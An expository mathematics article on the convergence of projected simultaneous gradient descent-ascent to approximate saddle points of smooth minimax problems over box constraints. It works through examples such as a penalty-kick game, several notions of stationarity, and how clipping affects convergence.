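# Convergence of gradient descent-ascent to approximate saddle points of smooth minimax problems over box constraints

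## Minimax problems, gradient descent-ascent and box constraints

A minimax problem is an optimisation problem with two players and one score. One player picks the variables x so as to make a function f(x, y) small, and the other picks y so as to make the same function large. The usual shorthand is

minₓ maxᵧ f(x, y), with x in X and y in Y,

where X and Y are the sets of choices open to each player. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the simplest method for such problems: at every step x moves a little way downhill on f, and y a little way uphill. A good run ends near a saddle point, a pair (x, y) from which neither player can gain by changing its own variables alone.

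A penalty kick in football is a small example of a minimax problem with box constraints. Suppose that the goalkeeper saves every shot on the side of the dive and no others. Let x run from −1 (always dive right) to 1 (always dive left), and y from −1 (always shoot left) to 1 (always shoot right), with directions as the kicker sees them. Values in between stand for mixtures, so x = 0 means diving each way half the time. The chance of a goal is (1 + xy)/2, so the keeper minimises and the kicker maximises f = xy over the square [−1, 1]². The saddle point is the centre, where both players choose each side with probability 1/2.

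The most prominent recent examples of minimax problems come from machine learning. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), training adjusts one neural network to produce imitations of real data and a second to tell the imitations from the real data. In adversarial training, an attacker alters each input within small limits to raise a classifier's error, while training adjusts the classifier to keep that worst-case error low.

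### The update, and why clipping is projection

The gradient of f is the list of its slopes, one for each variable, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Write ∇ₓf for the slopes in the x variables and ∇ᵧf for the slopes in the y variables. Projected simultaneous GDA starts from some pair (x₀, y₀) and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ − α ∇ₓf(xₜ, yₜ) )

yₜ₊₁ = P( yₜ + β ∇ᵧf(xₜ, yₜ) ).

The step sizes α and β are positive and need not be equal. P is the projection, which moves a player to the nearest allowed point if a step carries that player outside the allowed set. The method is called "simultaneous" because both lines use gradients from the same current pair (xₜ, yₜ).

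A box is a set in which each coordinate zᵢ has its own interval [lᵢ, uᵢ]. The standard case is the unit hypercube, where every interval is [0, 1]. Projection onto a general set can take a lot of computation, but projection onto a box only clips each coordinate to its interval. The projection of z is the point p in the box that minimises the squared distance Σᵢ(zᵢ − pᵢ)². Each term involves a single coordinate, and the limits on one coordinate do not depend on the others, so each term can be minimised separately. The best pᵢ is lᵢ if zᵢ < lᵢ, uᵢ if zᵢ > uᵢ, and zᵢ otherwise. Skaf (2005) coded this formula from Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*, alongside a general-purpose solver for the same problem.

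Projection onto a box acts on each coordinate separately, but projection onto other shapes can mix the coordinates. For example, projecting the point (2, 0.5) onto the square [−1, 1]² gives (1, 0.5), while projecting it onto the disc of radius 1 centred at the origin gives about (0.97, 0.24).

Gradient descent-ascent can be run by hand on the penalty game, where f = xy. The slope in x is y and the slope in y is x. With both step sizes at 1/2, the new x is x − y/2 and the new y is y + x/2, each clipped to the interval from −1 to 1. Suppose the keeper always dives left and the kicker shoots right three times in four, so the starting point is (1, 0.5).

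| Step | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.75, 1) | (0.75, 1) |
| 2 | (0.25, 1.375) | (0.25, 1) |
| 3 | (−0.25, 1.125) | (−0.25, 1) |

The keeper moves towards the kicker's favourite side while the kicker stays at the boundary, "always shoot right". Once x is negative, the kicker's slope changes sign, and the fourth step leads to (−0.75, 0.875). The points are now circling the centre, and Shugart and Altschuler (2025) note in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that on this square they keep cycling without settling, and only the boundary keeps them from moving farther out.

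A slightly different function gives the opposite result. For f = (x² − y²)/2 the slopes are x and −y, so with the same step sizes each step halves both coordinates, and the iterates move from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.125), straight towards the saddle point. Seung (2019), in *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation*, draws the same contrast for the continuous-time version of the method and notes that the two functions differ only by a 45-degree rotation.

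### Variants that change the theorems

In alternating GDA, the x player moves first, and the y player then uses the gradient at the new x. From (1, 0.5), the first round of the penalty game would give y = 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875, whereas the simultaneous update gave 1. This difference alters the path over many steps, and a theorem about one version does not automatically hold for the other.

Theorems also differ in which point of the run they apply to. Some apply to the last iterate, which is the final point the method visits, some to the average iterate, which is the mean of all the points visited, and some to the best point visited. The algorithm in Lin, Jin and Jordan's *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2025) returns one of the visited x's at random. In the penalty game, the average is usable because the average of two mixtures is another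 mixture. Averages are much less usable for neural networks. Shugart and Altschuler describe averaged iterates in GAN training as nonsensical models, which is why last-iterate results matter so much there.

Gradients may also be noisy. Computing a full gradient for a large model requires a pass over all the training data, so practitioners estimate it from a random sample. Lin and colleagues analyse a stochastic version of GDA, assuming that the estimates are correct on average and that their expected squared error is at most σ². Averaging M independent estimates reduces this bound to σ²/M but takes M times as much computation.

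### Smoothness, convexity and the condition number

A function is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖ for all points z and z′.

The gradient at one point is then close to the gradient nearby. In minimisation, with a single player, this is enough to guarantee progress. Smoothness implies that f(z′) is at most f(z) + ∇f(z)·(z′ − z) + (L/2)‖z′ − z‖², so the gradient step z′ = z − ∇f(z)/L lowers the value by at least ‖∇f(z)‖²/(2L). This argument fails with two players. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, f can rise or fall from one step to the next, and no obvious quantity has to decrease. For example, the function xy is smooth with L = 1, but the run above did not settle.

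Smoothness limits how fast the slope of f can change, while convexity constrains its overall shape. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if that line never passes above it. A differentiable convex function never falls below any of its tangents, so finding zero slope at a point is enough to show that the point is a global minimum.

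Chewi's *Lectures on Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound for minimizing functions on the d-dimensional unit hypercube when the only assumption is that a function's value changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. In the worst case, any deterministic method that uses only function values needs at least ⌊L/(2ε)⌋^d evaluations to get within ε of the minimum. For d = 10, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is ten billion evaluations. Chewi adds that variants of the result hold for methods that also receive gradients.

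A minimax problem with objective f is convex-concave if f is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. The product xy is convex-concave, though not strictly, because it is linear in each variable and linear functions are both convex and concave.

Strong convexity rules out such flat cases. A function is strongly convex with constant μ if it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (μ/2)‖z‖², and strong concavity is the mirror image. The condition number κ = L/μ is the ratio of the largest curvature the function may have to the smallest. For example, the function (z₁² + 100 z₂²)/2 is a long, narrow valley with L = 100, μ = 1 and κ = 100. Gradient descent with step size 1/100 sets z₂ to zero in one step but shrinks z₁ by only one per cent per step. This is why gradient methods are slow when the condition number is large.

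### Counting cost in queries

Optimisation theorists usually measure a method's work by the number of queries it makes, where one query evaluates f and its gradient at a chosen point. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) credit this measure to Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin. Their model treats f as a black box that the method can learn about only through queries.

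The count is always for the worst function in a class. Chewi remarks that the count would be meaningless for a single function, because a "method" could simply print the known answer. The class must also limit the distance from the starting point to a solution, or the worst-case count would be infinite. A box provides this limit automatically, because no two of its points are farther apart than its longest diagonal.

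The number of queries can understate computing time, because a method could in principle do unlimited work between one query and the next. Chewi nevertheless finds that the model generally agrees with practice, and Gasnikov and colleagues explain that computing the gradient is generally the part of a gradient method's step that takes the most computation. A step of simultaneous GDA uses one query, while a round of alternating GDA uses two because the second player needs the gradient at a new point.

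Query counts are given in big-O notation, which records how they grow and drops constant factors. Gradient descent on a smooth convex function gets within ε of the minimum in O(LR²/ε) queries, where R is the starting distance from a solution, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many queries. If the function is also strongly convex, the count is O(κ log(LR²/ε)), and each further digit of accuracy adds only a fixed number of queries. Ω denotes a lower bound, a number of queries that no method of the stated kind can beat on the whole class of problems, and Õ is big-O that also drops logarithmic factors. Theorems about GDA include rates of both 1/ε² and 1/ε⁶, and halving ε multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 64.

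### From von Neumann to adversarial networks

John von Neumann presented the first minimax theorem in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, quotes his description of the payoff in a two-person game as "being tugged at from two sides". In a penalty kick, for example, if each player must commit to one side, whoever commits first loses, so the order of play decides the result. Von Neumann let players choose probabilities instead and proved that the order then makes no difference, because the largest payoff the maximiser can guarantee equals the smallest the minimiser can enforce. His proof covered a wider class of continuous functions than such games need. Its central step shows that a function of two scalar variables, each confined to an interval, has a saddle point, so the first minimax proof already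 used a box constraint. The theorem establishes that a solution exists but gives no practical way to find one.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed a method for approximating saddle points in a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*. One player moves along the gradient and the other against it, in continuous time. All variables must stay non-negative, and a variable at zero stays there as long as its slope would push it lower, an early rule similar to clipping. Arrow and Hurwicz interpreted the process as a planned economy in which plant managers expand output when its social value exceeds its marginal cost, and price-fixers raise prices when demand exceeds supply.

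They also knew that this "naive" method oscillates when f is linear in both players' variables, as xy is. To prevent this, they altered f by raising the constraint terms to a power above one, so that the function curved. They proved that, for the altered problem, the maximising player's variables converge to their saddle-point values if the process starts close enough to the saddle point.

Early computer runs of the method already showed that the boundary and the step size interact. Arrow and Hurwicz (1957), in *On Gradient Methods for Approaching Constrained Maxima*, include an appendix by T. Marschak on runs on RAND's Johnniac machine. Marschak first tried replacing any negative value with zero at the end of each step, but the distance to the solution fluctuated when it should have fallen steadily. Halving the step until the variable landed within a tiny interval around zero worked much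 better. Marschak used four-stage Runge-Kutta steps, which are more elaborate than the update above, so these results don't settle how clipped GDA behaves.

Lin and colleagues attribute the recent surge of work on nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems to GANs, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, and to adversarial learning. When f comes from a neural network, we cannot safely assume that it is convex in x or concave in y. Von Neumann's theorem then no longer guarantees a saddle point, and one may not exist. Even where some weaker kind of solution exists, finding it may take exponentially many queries, as the title of *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) states. The penalty game has an obvious saddle point, but the update circles it. For which functions f, and which boxes, does projected simultaneous GDA settle near a saddle point, and how many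 queries does it take?

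## What counts as an approximate saddle point

Theorists measure how close a point is to a saddle point in several ways, and these measures can give opposite results. For example, let f(x, y) = (x − y)², where x is chosen to minimise f, y is chosen to maximise it, and both lie in [0, 1]. The pair (0, 0) satisfies the usual first-order condition exactly, but x = 0 is as bad a choice as the minimising player can make, because the maximising player can respond with y = 1.

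### Saddle points and the duality gap

A pair (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, if

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for every x in X and every y in Y.

The left inequality rules out a gain for the maximising player, and the right one rules out a gain for the minimising player.

Two functions turn this condition into a score. The value function Φ(x) = maxᵧ f(x, y) is the worst case that the minimising player faces after choosing x. Its counterpart Ψ(y) = minₓ f(x, y) is the worst case for the maximising player. The duality gap is

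gap(x, y) = Φ(x) − Ψ(y) = [Φ(x) − f(x, y)] + [f(x, y) − Ψ(y)].

The first bracket is the most the maximising player could gain by changing y, and the second is the most the minimising player could gain by changing x. Neither can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at a saddle point. The penalty game has f = xy on [−1, 1]², so Φ(x) = |x|, Ψ(y) = −|y|, and the gap is |x| + |y|. At the starting pair (1, 0.5) the gap is 1.5, because the kicker could gain 0.5 by always shooting right and the keeper could gain 1 by always diving right.

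Some problems have no pair with a small gap. Since Ψ(y) ≤ f(x, y) ≤ Φ(x) for every pair, the largest value of Ψ (the "max-min") never exceeds the smallest value of Φ (the "min-max"). On a box, a saddle point exists exactly when the two are equal. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives (x − y)² on the unit square as an example with no saddle point. If x is chosen first, the maximising player picks the endpoint farther from x, so Φ(x) is the larger of x² and (1 − x)², which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If y is chosen first, the minimising player sets x = y, so Ψ(y) = 0 for every y. The gap is therefore at least 1/4 at every pair, and at least one player can always gain 1/8 or more.

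A convex-concave function always has a saddle point on a box. This follows from Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of von Neumann's theorem, which makes min-max and max-min equal when f is convex-concave, the players' sets are convex and at least one of them is closed and bounded. The theorem does not cover (x − y)², which is convex in both x and y, because it requires concavity in y. Other functions may still have a saddle point, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether even an approximate one exists is NP-hard, so no fast general test exists unless P = NP.

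### Game-stationary points and three ways to score them

Game stationarity asks for less. It only requires that neither player can gain at first order, that is, by following its own slope:

∇ₓf(x\*, y\*)·(x − x\*) ≥ 0 for every x in X,

∇ᵧf(x\*, y\*)·(y − y\*) ≤ 0 for every y in Y.

Over a box, each coordinate must either have zero slope or sit at an end of its interval with the slope pushing it outwards.

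For (x − y)², the slope in x is 2(x − y), so the minimising player wants to lower x if x > y and raise it if x < y. The constraints allow both moves because they bring x closer to y, which is in the same interval. The game-stationary pairs are therefore exactly the diagonal x = y, where both slopes vanish. (With equal step sizes, GDA reaches the diagonal only after clipping has stopped one of the players.) No diagonal pair is a saddle point, because y = x is the worst choice for the maximising player and any change in y would help. These pairs are still stationary because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

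Papers relax the exact condition in different ways, so the same ε can mean quite different things. Suppose each player controls one variable. For each player, let a be the absolute value of the objective's slope in that variable, and let d be the distance from the variable to its bound in the direction of the player's gradient step.

The strictest version is the ε-game-stationary point that Pan, Zheng and Li (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, use:

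dist(0, ∇ₓf + N_X(x)) ≤ ε and dist(0, −∇ᵧf + N_Y(y)) ≤ ε.

Here the normal cone N_X(x) is the set of directions that point straight out of X at x. It contains only zero when x is in the interior. The score is a if the player has any room to move, and zero otherwise.

An ε-first-order Nash point replaces the two zeros in the exact condition with −ε and ε. If a variable's partial derivative has absolute value a, and the variable is at distance d from the boundary in the direction of its GDA step, its score under this definition is the product ad. The GDA fixed-point residual is the distance that one step of projected simultaneous GDA with step size 1 moves the pair. Clipping stops each variable at the boundary, so its score under this measure is the smaller of a and d.

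| Slope a | Room d | Game stationarity | First-order Nash | Fixed-point residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) works out how much is lost when a bound on the Nash score is converted into a bound on the residual. If ad ≤ ε, the smaller of a and d is at most √ε, so with two variables the pair moves at most √(2ε). The second row of the table shows that the square root can occur. In the other direction the loss is only a constant factor, because ad is the smaller of the two numbers times the larger, and the slopes and the room on a box are both bounded.

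In the third row, a point right next to a wall has a game-stationarity value of 1, but after one more GDA step the value is at most (1 + L)r, where r is the residual before the step. This is because the step itself accounts for a slope of at most r and, by smoothness, the slopes change by at most Lr during the step.

Daskalakis and colleagues also use a definition that limits changes in f instead of its slopes. In an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium, neither player can gain ε by moving a distance of at most δ. If δ < ε/G, where G is the steepest slope of f, every pair qualifies because f cannot change by ε within that distance. If δ < √(2ε/L), some pair always qualifies, and any pair with a small enough GDA residual is one. For example, with G = L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires a residual of at most 0.0045. Conversely, they guarantee a residual of at most 0.01 for a local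 min-max equilibrium with ε of about 0.000002 and δ of about 0.0014. If δ is as large as the box, the definition describes an approximate saddle point, which may not exist.

For any smooth f, a small duality gap implies approximate game stationarity. If a player's projected step of size 1/L covers a distance s, taking it gains that player at least Ls²/2, so at a pair with duality gap ε such a step has length at most √(2ε/L). In particular, every saddle point is game-stationary. The converse needs f to be convex in x and concave in y. A convex function lies above its tangent planes, so the minimising player can gain no more than the largest decrease of the tangent plane over the box. The same argument bounds the maximising player's gain when f is concave in y, so an ε-first-order Nash point has a duality gap of at most 2ε.

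### Why a game-stationary point always exists on a box

One step of projected simultaneous GDA maps the box to itself. This map is continuous because the gradient is continuous and projection never moves two points farther apart. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so the GDA step leaves at least one pair in the box unchanged. In one dimension, a continuous map F from [0, 1] to itself has F(0) ≥ 0 and F(1) ≤ 1, so F(x) − x is at least zero at x = 0 and at most zero at x = 1, and must equal zero somewhere in [0, 1].

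If the GDA step leaves a pair unchanged, the pair's residual is zero, so it is exactly game-stationary. Daskalakis and colleagues use this argument, which requires no convexity or concavity, but it does not show how to find such a pair.

The box constraints matter because a function may have no point with zero gradient. For example, x + y has slope 1 in both variables everywhere, so GDA would never stop without constraints. On the unit square, the pair (0, 1) is game-stationary because the constraints block both descent in x and ascent in y. Daskalakis and colleagues show that deciding whether a function on the hypercube has a point with a nearly zero gradient is NP-hard, even when "nearly zero" only means a norm below 1/24.

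### The value function and its Moreau envelope

Many users care only about x, so their problem is to minimise Φ, and they use y only to compute the worst case. A best x always exists because Φ is continuous and a continuous function has a minimum on a box. But Φ can have kinks even if f is smooth. For example, if f = xy with x free and y between −1 and 1, the maximising y jumps from −1 to 1 as x increases through zero, and Φ(x) = |x|.

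Checking that the slope of Φ at x has size at most ε does not work as a test of whether x is nearly stationary, as *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) explains. For example, the slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum, so for any ε below 1 the test accepts only x = 0 and rejects x = 0.000000001 just as it rejects x = 1000.

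The usual remedy is to smooth Φ first. The Moreau envelope of Φ with parameter λ > 0 is

Φ_λ(x) = min over w of [ Φ(w) + ‖w − x‖²/(2λ) ].

The Moreau envelope of Φ at x is the minimum over w of Φ(w) plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between w and x. For Φ(x) = |x| and λ = 1/2, it is the minimum of |w| + (w − x)². If |x| ≤ 1/2, the best w is 0 and the envelope is x², which replaces the kink at 0 with a parabola. If |x| > 1/2, the best w lies 1/2 closer to zero than x does, and the envelope is |x| − 1/4.

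The standard choice is λ = 1/(2L), where L is the smoothness constant of f, because smoothness limits how sharply f can curve downwards in x. Adding (L/2)‖x‖² makes f convex in x for every fixed y, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so Φ is weakly convex, meaning that Φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex. With this λ, the penalty is L‖w − x‖², which has twice the curvature needed for convexity. The sum Φ(w) + L‖w − x‖² therefore has a single minimiser, x̂, and the envelope is differentiable with gradient 2L(x − x̂). Setting Φ to infinity outside the box keeps w inside it.

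A point x is ε-optimization-stationary if this gradient has length at most ε:

‖∇Φ_{1/(2L)}(x)‖ ≤ ε, or equivalently ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε/(2L).

Lin and colleagues note that x̂ itself passes the naive slope test with tolerance ε, so any x close to a point where Φ is nearly flat meets the definition.

For f = xy, the constant L is 1, so the Moreau envelope of max_y f(x, y) with the standard parameter 1/2 has gradient 2x near zero. For ε below 1, x is therefore ε-optimization-stationary exactly when |x| ≤ ε/2, whatever y is. At the pair (0, 1), x is exactly optimization-stationary, but the pair is not game-stationary because the slope in x is 1. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (Li, Zhu and So, 2022) uses this example to show that the two notions differ, since (0, 0) is the only exactly game-stationary pair even though x = 0 minimizes max_y f(x, y) in every pair (0, y).

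Conversely, a game-stationary point need not be optimization-stationary. An example is (x − y)² on the unit square, where L = 4. For ε < 1, the ε-optimization-stationary points are those with |x − 1/2| ≤ ε/8. The pair (0, 0) is exactly game-stationary but is not one of these points, and Φ(0) = 1 is the maximum of Φ.

### Converting between the two when f is concave in y

Concavity in y removes the largest disagreements between optimization-stationarity and game-stationarity. Li and colleagues show that every exactly optimization-stationary x then has a y with which it forms a game-stationary pair. Conversely, the x of any game-stationary pair is optimization-stationary. *Proximal Gradient Descent Ascent Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2025) extends this correspondence to problems on curved surfaces.

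With tolerances, one direction loses accuracy. Li and colleagues prove that the x of an ε-game-stationary pair is optimization-stationary with a tolerance of order √ε. To see where the square root comes from, let D be the diameter of Y and s the distance from x to x̂. Concavity in y gives Φ(x) ≤ f(x, y) + εD. Since Φ(x̂) ≥ f(x̂, y), smoothness gives Φ(x̂) ≥ f(x, y) − εs − Ls²/2. Since x̂ minimises the bracket in the envelope, Φ(x̂) + Ls² ≤ Φ(x). Together these give Ls²/2 ≤ ε(D + s), which allows s to be as large as order √ε.

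This loss can occur. Take f = y(0.01 − 0.1x) + z²/2, where the minimising player controls x and z without limits and y lies between 0 and 1. The z term is there to make L equal to 1. With all three variables at 0, the slopes in x and z are 0 and the slope in y is 0.01, so the point is 0.01-game-stationary. But near x = 0 the maximising player's best reply is y = 1, which gives Φ = 0.01 − 0.1x + z²/2. The bracket in the envelope is then smallest at x = 0.05 and z = 0, so the gradient of the envelope has length 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The maximising player would gain only 0.01 by switching to y = 1, but the switch would change the slope in x from 0 to −0.1.

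The loss is smaller if f rises steeply towards its maximum in y. Li and colleagues assume that the slope in y is at least a constant times the θ-th power of the gap between f and its maximum, and obtain a tolerance of order ε^min{1, 1/(2θ)}. Strongly concave functions satisfy this assumption with θ = 1/2, so only a constant factor is lost. *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2022) gives the same exponent.

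If x is ε-optimization-stationary, moving it slightly gives the first half of an ε-game-stationary pair, with the same ε. To find the pair, add the penalty L‖w − x‖² to f(w, y). The resulting problem is convex in w and concave in y, so it has a saddle point (x̂, y\*). At that point the gradient of f in x balances the gradient of the penalty, which has length at most ε, and y\* is a best reply to x̂. So (x̂, y\*) is ε-game-stationary, and x̂ is within ε/(2L) of x. However, x̂ and y\* still have to be computed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization*, warn that approximate guarantees of the two kinds are not interchangeable without such extra work, and they prove separate bounds for each.

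### Local minimax points

Both kinds of stationarity are first-order conditions, and neither distinguishes a minimum from a maximum. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, propose a definition that does, and that also respects the order of play. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if

- y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, y), and
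- for every small enough radius r, x\* is a local minimum of the function gᵣ(x) = max f(x, y) over all y within r of y\*.

The second condition lets the maximising player answer a change in x, but only with a nearby y. An example is f = −x² + 5xy − y² at (0, 0). If y stays at 0, then f = −x², so the minimising player can lower f by moving x in either direction, and (0, 0) is not even a local saddle point. But the maximising player's best reply to x is y = 5x/2, which makes f equal to 21x²/4. Any move away from x = 0 therefore raises f once the maximising player replies, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

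Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, and every local minimax point in the interior has zero gradient. However, local minimax points may not exist, and f(x, y) = (x − y)² has none on the unit square. For any x, a local maximum in y must be at an endpoint other than x, so the minimising player can lower f by moving x towards y. This rules out even (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1), the pairs with the best worst-case value. At x = 1/2, both endpoints maximise f, but the local definition considers only values of y near one of them.

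Jin and colleagues point out that letting players choose probability distributions, as von Neumann did, makes min-max equal max-min for every continuous f on closed and bounded sets. For (x − y)², the minimising player plays 1/2, the maximising player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expected value is 1/4. However, each player now has to search over distributions, which form an infinite-dimensional space.

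### A robust x or a balanced pair

The case for optimization stationarity is strongest when only x will be used. Lin and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, where practitioners want a classifier that withstands attack and have no use for the particular attack found at the end of training. Jin and colleagues add that adversarial training and GANs both have an inherent order of play. In adversarial training, the attacker sees the classifier before choosing the noise, and game stationarity does not account for this order.

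Lin and colleagues go too far when they equate any stationary point of Φ with a robust classifier. Li and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = x³ − 2xy − y² on [−1, 1]². The maximizing y is −x, so Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) = x³ + x². The point x = −2/3 is optimization-stationary but is a local maximum of Φ, with a value of 4/27 against a minimum of 0. Anyone training such a model should also estimate Φ at the final x rather than rely on the stationarity guarantee alone.

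One argument for game stationarity is that in some problems both players' strategies matter. In the penalty game, x = 0 is satisfactory for the keeper whatever the kicker does, but the kicker also needs a strategy, and only the pair (0, 0) provides one. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a radio network in which a jammer poses as an ordinary user and adjusts its power at the same time as everyone else, so there is no order of play.

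Game stationarity is also easy to check, because it takes only one query to get the slopes at a pair, which are then clipped. Checking optimization stationarity requires the maximum over y, which is manageable when f is concave in y but may be computationally intractable otherwise, as Razaviyayn and colleagues note. They also show that without concavity, solutions of the min-max problem need not be game-stationary. For f = 0.2xy − cos(y), with x in [−1, 1] and y in [−2π, 2π], the two solutions are (0, π) and (0, −π). Neither is game-stationary, because the slope in x is 0.2π or −0.2π, about 0.63 in size.

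The choice of target depends mostly on f. If f is concave in y and only x will be used, optimization stationarity is the better target. A game-stationarity guarantee of 0.01 is not enough for a user who wants an optimization-stationarity tolerance of 0.01, because the square root in the conversion may turn it into 0.1. The minimum number of queries also grows at different rates for the two notions, as Pan and colleagues prove. If f is not concave in y, game stationarity is the only target that always exists on a box and that anyone can verify, but it can be a very weak guarantee, as the pair (0, 0) on (x − y)² shows.

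## What projection onto a box changes

Projected GDA and plain GDA take identical steps until a step would leave the box. Projection then clips the iterate back to the box, which can make a run that would otherwise spiral forever stop exactly at a saddle point within ten steps. Clipping can also make the method stop at a pair where one player has made the worst possible choice.

### Clipping never moves two points apart

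Clipping two numbers to the same interval cannot increase the distance between them. Squaring these distances and adding them over the coordinates gives ‖P(a) − P(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ for any two points a and b. The same inequality holds for projection onto any closed convex set, as recalled in *Finite Convergence Analysis and Weak Sharp Solutions for Variational Inequalities* (Al-Homidan, Ansari and Nguyen, 2017).

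Many convergence proofs survive the addition of constraints because of this inequality. For a pair z = (x, y), let F(z) = (∇ₓf(z), −∇ᵧf(z)), so that with equal step sizes the step before clipping is T(z) = z − αF(z). Suppose that T shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a factor q < 1, and let z\* be a pair that the projected step leaves unchanged. Then

‖zₜ₊₁ − z\*‖ = ‖P(T(zₜ)) − P(T(z\*))‖ ≤ ‖T(zₜ) − T(z\*)‖ ≤ q ‖zₜ − z\*‖.

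Nothing here requires T(z\*) = z\*, so the argument also covers a solution on the boundary where the slopes push outwards.

For f strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, Al-Homidan and colleagues give the bound

(1 + α(2μ − αL²)) ‖zₜ₊₁ − z\*‖² ≤ ‖zₜ − z\*‖²,

so the distance to the solution shrinks at every step if α is below 2μ/L². For f = (x² − y²)/2 with step size 1/2, the bound guarantees a factor of about 0.76 per step, and the true factor is 0.5.

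*The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) studies a game in which each player divides a fixed total among several options. Projected gradient steps converge to the game's unique equilibrium from every starting point. If the players instead take turns playing their best replies, almost every starting point in one two-player example leads to a cycle between two outcomes.

### Bounded distances and gradients

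Smoothness limits how fast the gradient changes, and on a box this also limits how large the gradient can get. If the gradient is L-Lipschitz and D is the length of the box's longest diagonal, the gradient's norm anywhere in the box is at most its norm at one chosen point plus LD. For example, the partial derivatives of x + y + xy/2 lie between 1 and 1.5 on the unit square but are unbounded on the whole plane.

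These bounds enter convergence rates through one inequality. Any point w in the box is its own projection, so clipping cannot take the iterate farther from w. Expanding the square gives

‖zₜ₊₁ − w‖² ≤ ‖zₜ − w‖² − 2α F(zₜ)·(zₜ − w) + α²‖F(zₜ)‖².

Let G be the largest size of the gradient on the box. Adding up the inequality over N steps makes the distances cancel except for the first and last, which leaves

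2α Σ F(zₜ)·(zₜ − w) ≤ D² + N α²G².

Guarantees for averaged iterates start from here, so they contain both D and G. D can grow with the number of variables, because the diagonal of the unit hypercube in d dimensions is √d. With a million variables, D is 1,000 even though no variable can move by more than 1.

### Why a small gradient is the wrong test

Unconstrained minimisation usually stops when the gradient is small, but on a box that may never happen. For f = x + y + xy/2 on the unit square, the gradient has length 1.80 even at the saddle point (0, 1). The stopping rule therefore uses the fixed-point residual, computed with the method's own step size. Dividing the residual by that step size, as is common in papers, makes it equal to the gradient's length wherever no clipping occurs.

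Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* that the exact solutions do not depend on the step size. A slope that pushes a variable into a wall still does so when multiplied by any positive step size. The step size does affect which points count as approximate solutions. At the pair (0.05, 1), the slope in x is 1.5 and x can fall by only 0.05 before it reaches the wall. After division by the step size, the residual is 0.05 for step size 1, 0.5 for step size 0.1 and 1.5 for step size 0.01. Residuals from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same step size and scaling.

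The boundary is also where a min-max problem differs most visibly from minimisation. Kalavasis and colleagues note that inside the box both kinds of problem have the same first-order solutions, the points with zero gradient. On the boundary, the solutions also depend on whether each variable is minimised or maximised. For f = x + y on the unit square, minimising over both variables leads to (0, 0), while GDA, which minimises over x and maximises over y, leads to (0, 1). In their hardness proof, gradient estimates borrowed from minimisation could not rule out false solutions near the boundary, so they had to analyse that region separately.

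### Reaching a corner in finitely many steps

In the earlier example f = x + y + xy/2, x minimises and y maximises. The slopes in x and y are 1 + y/2 and 1 + x/2, which are both at least 1 on the unit square. With step size 0.1, each step therefore lowers x by at least 0.1 until it reaches 0 and raises y by at least 0.1 until it reaches 1. GDA reaches the saddle point (0, 1) exactly in at most 10 steps from any start. From the opposite corner (1, 0), it is at about (0.56, 0.57) after four steps and (0.005, 1) after eight, and it reaches the saddle point on the ninth.

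A similar argument works near a corner for any smooth f, even without convexity or concavity. Suppose every slope at some corner pushes outwards with size at least m. By smoothness, every slope keeps its direction and has size at least m/2 at all pairs within distance m/(2L). From any start in that region, each variable moves at least αm/2 per step towards its wall, so GDA reaches the corner within 1/(αL) steps, rounded up. The corner is only guaranteed to be a local saddle point, so a player might still gain by moving far across the box.

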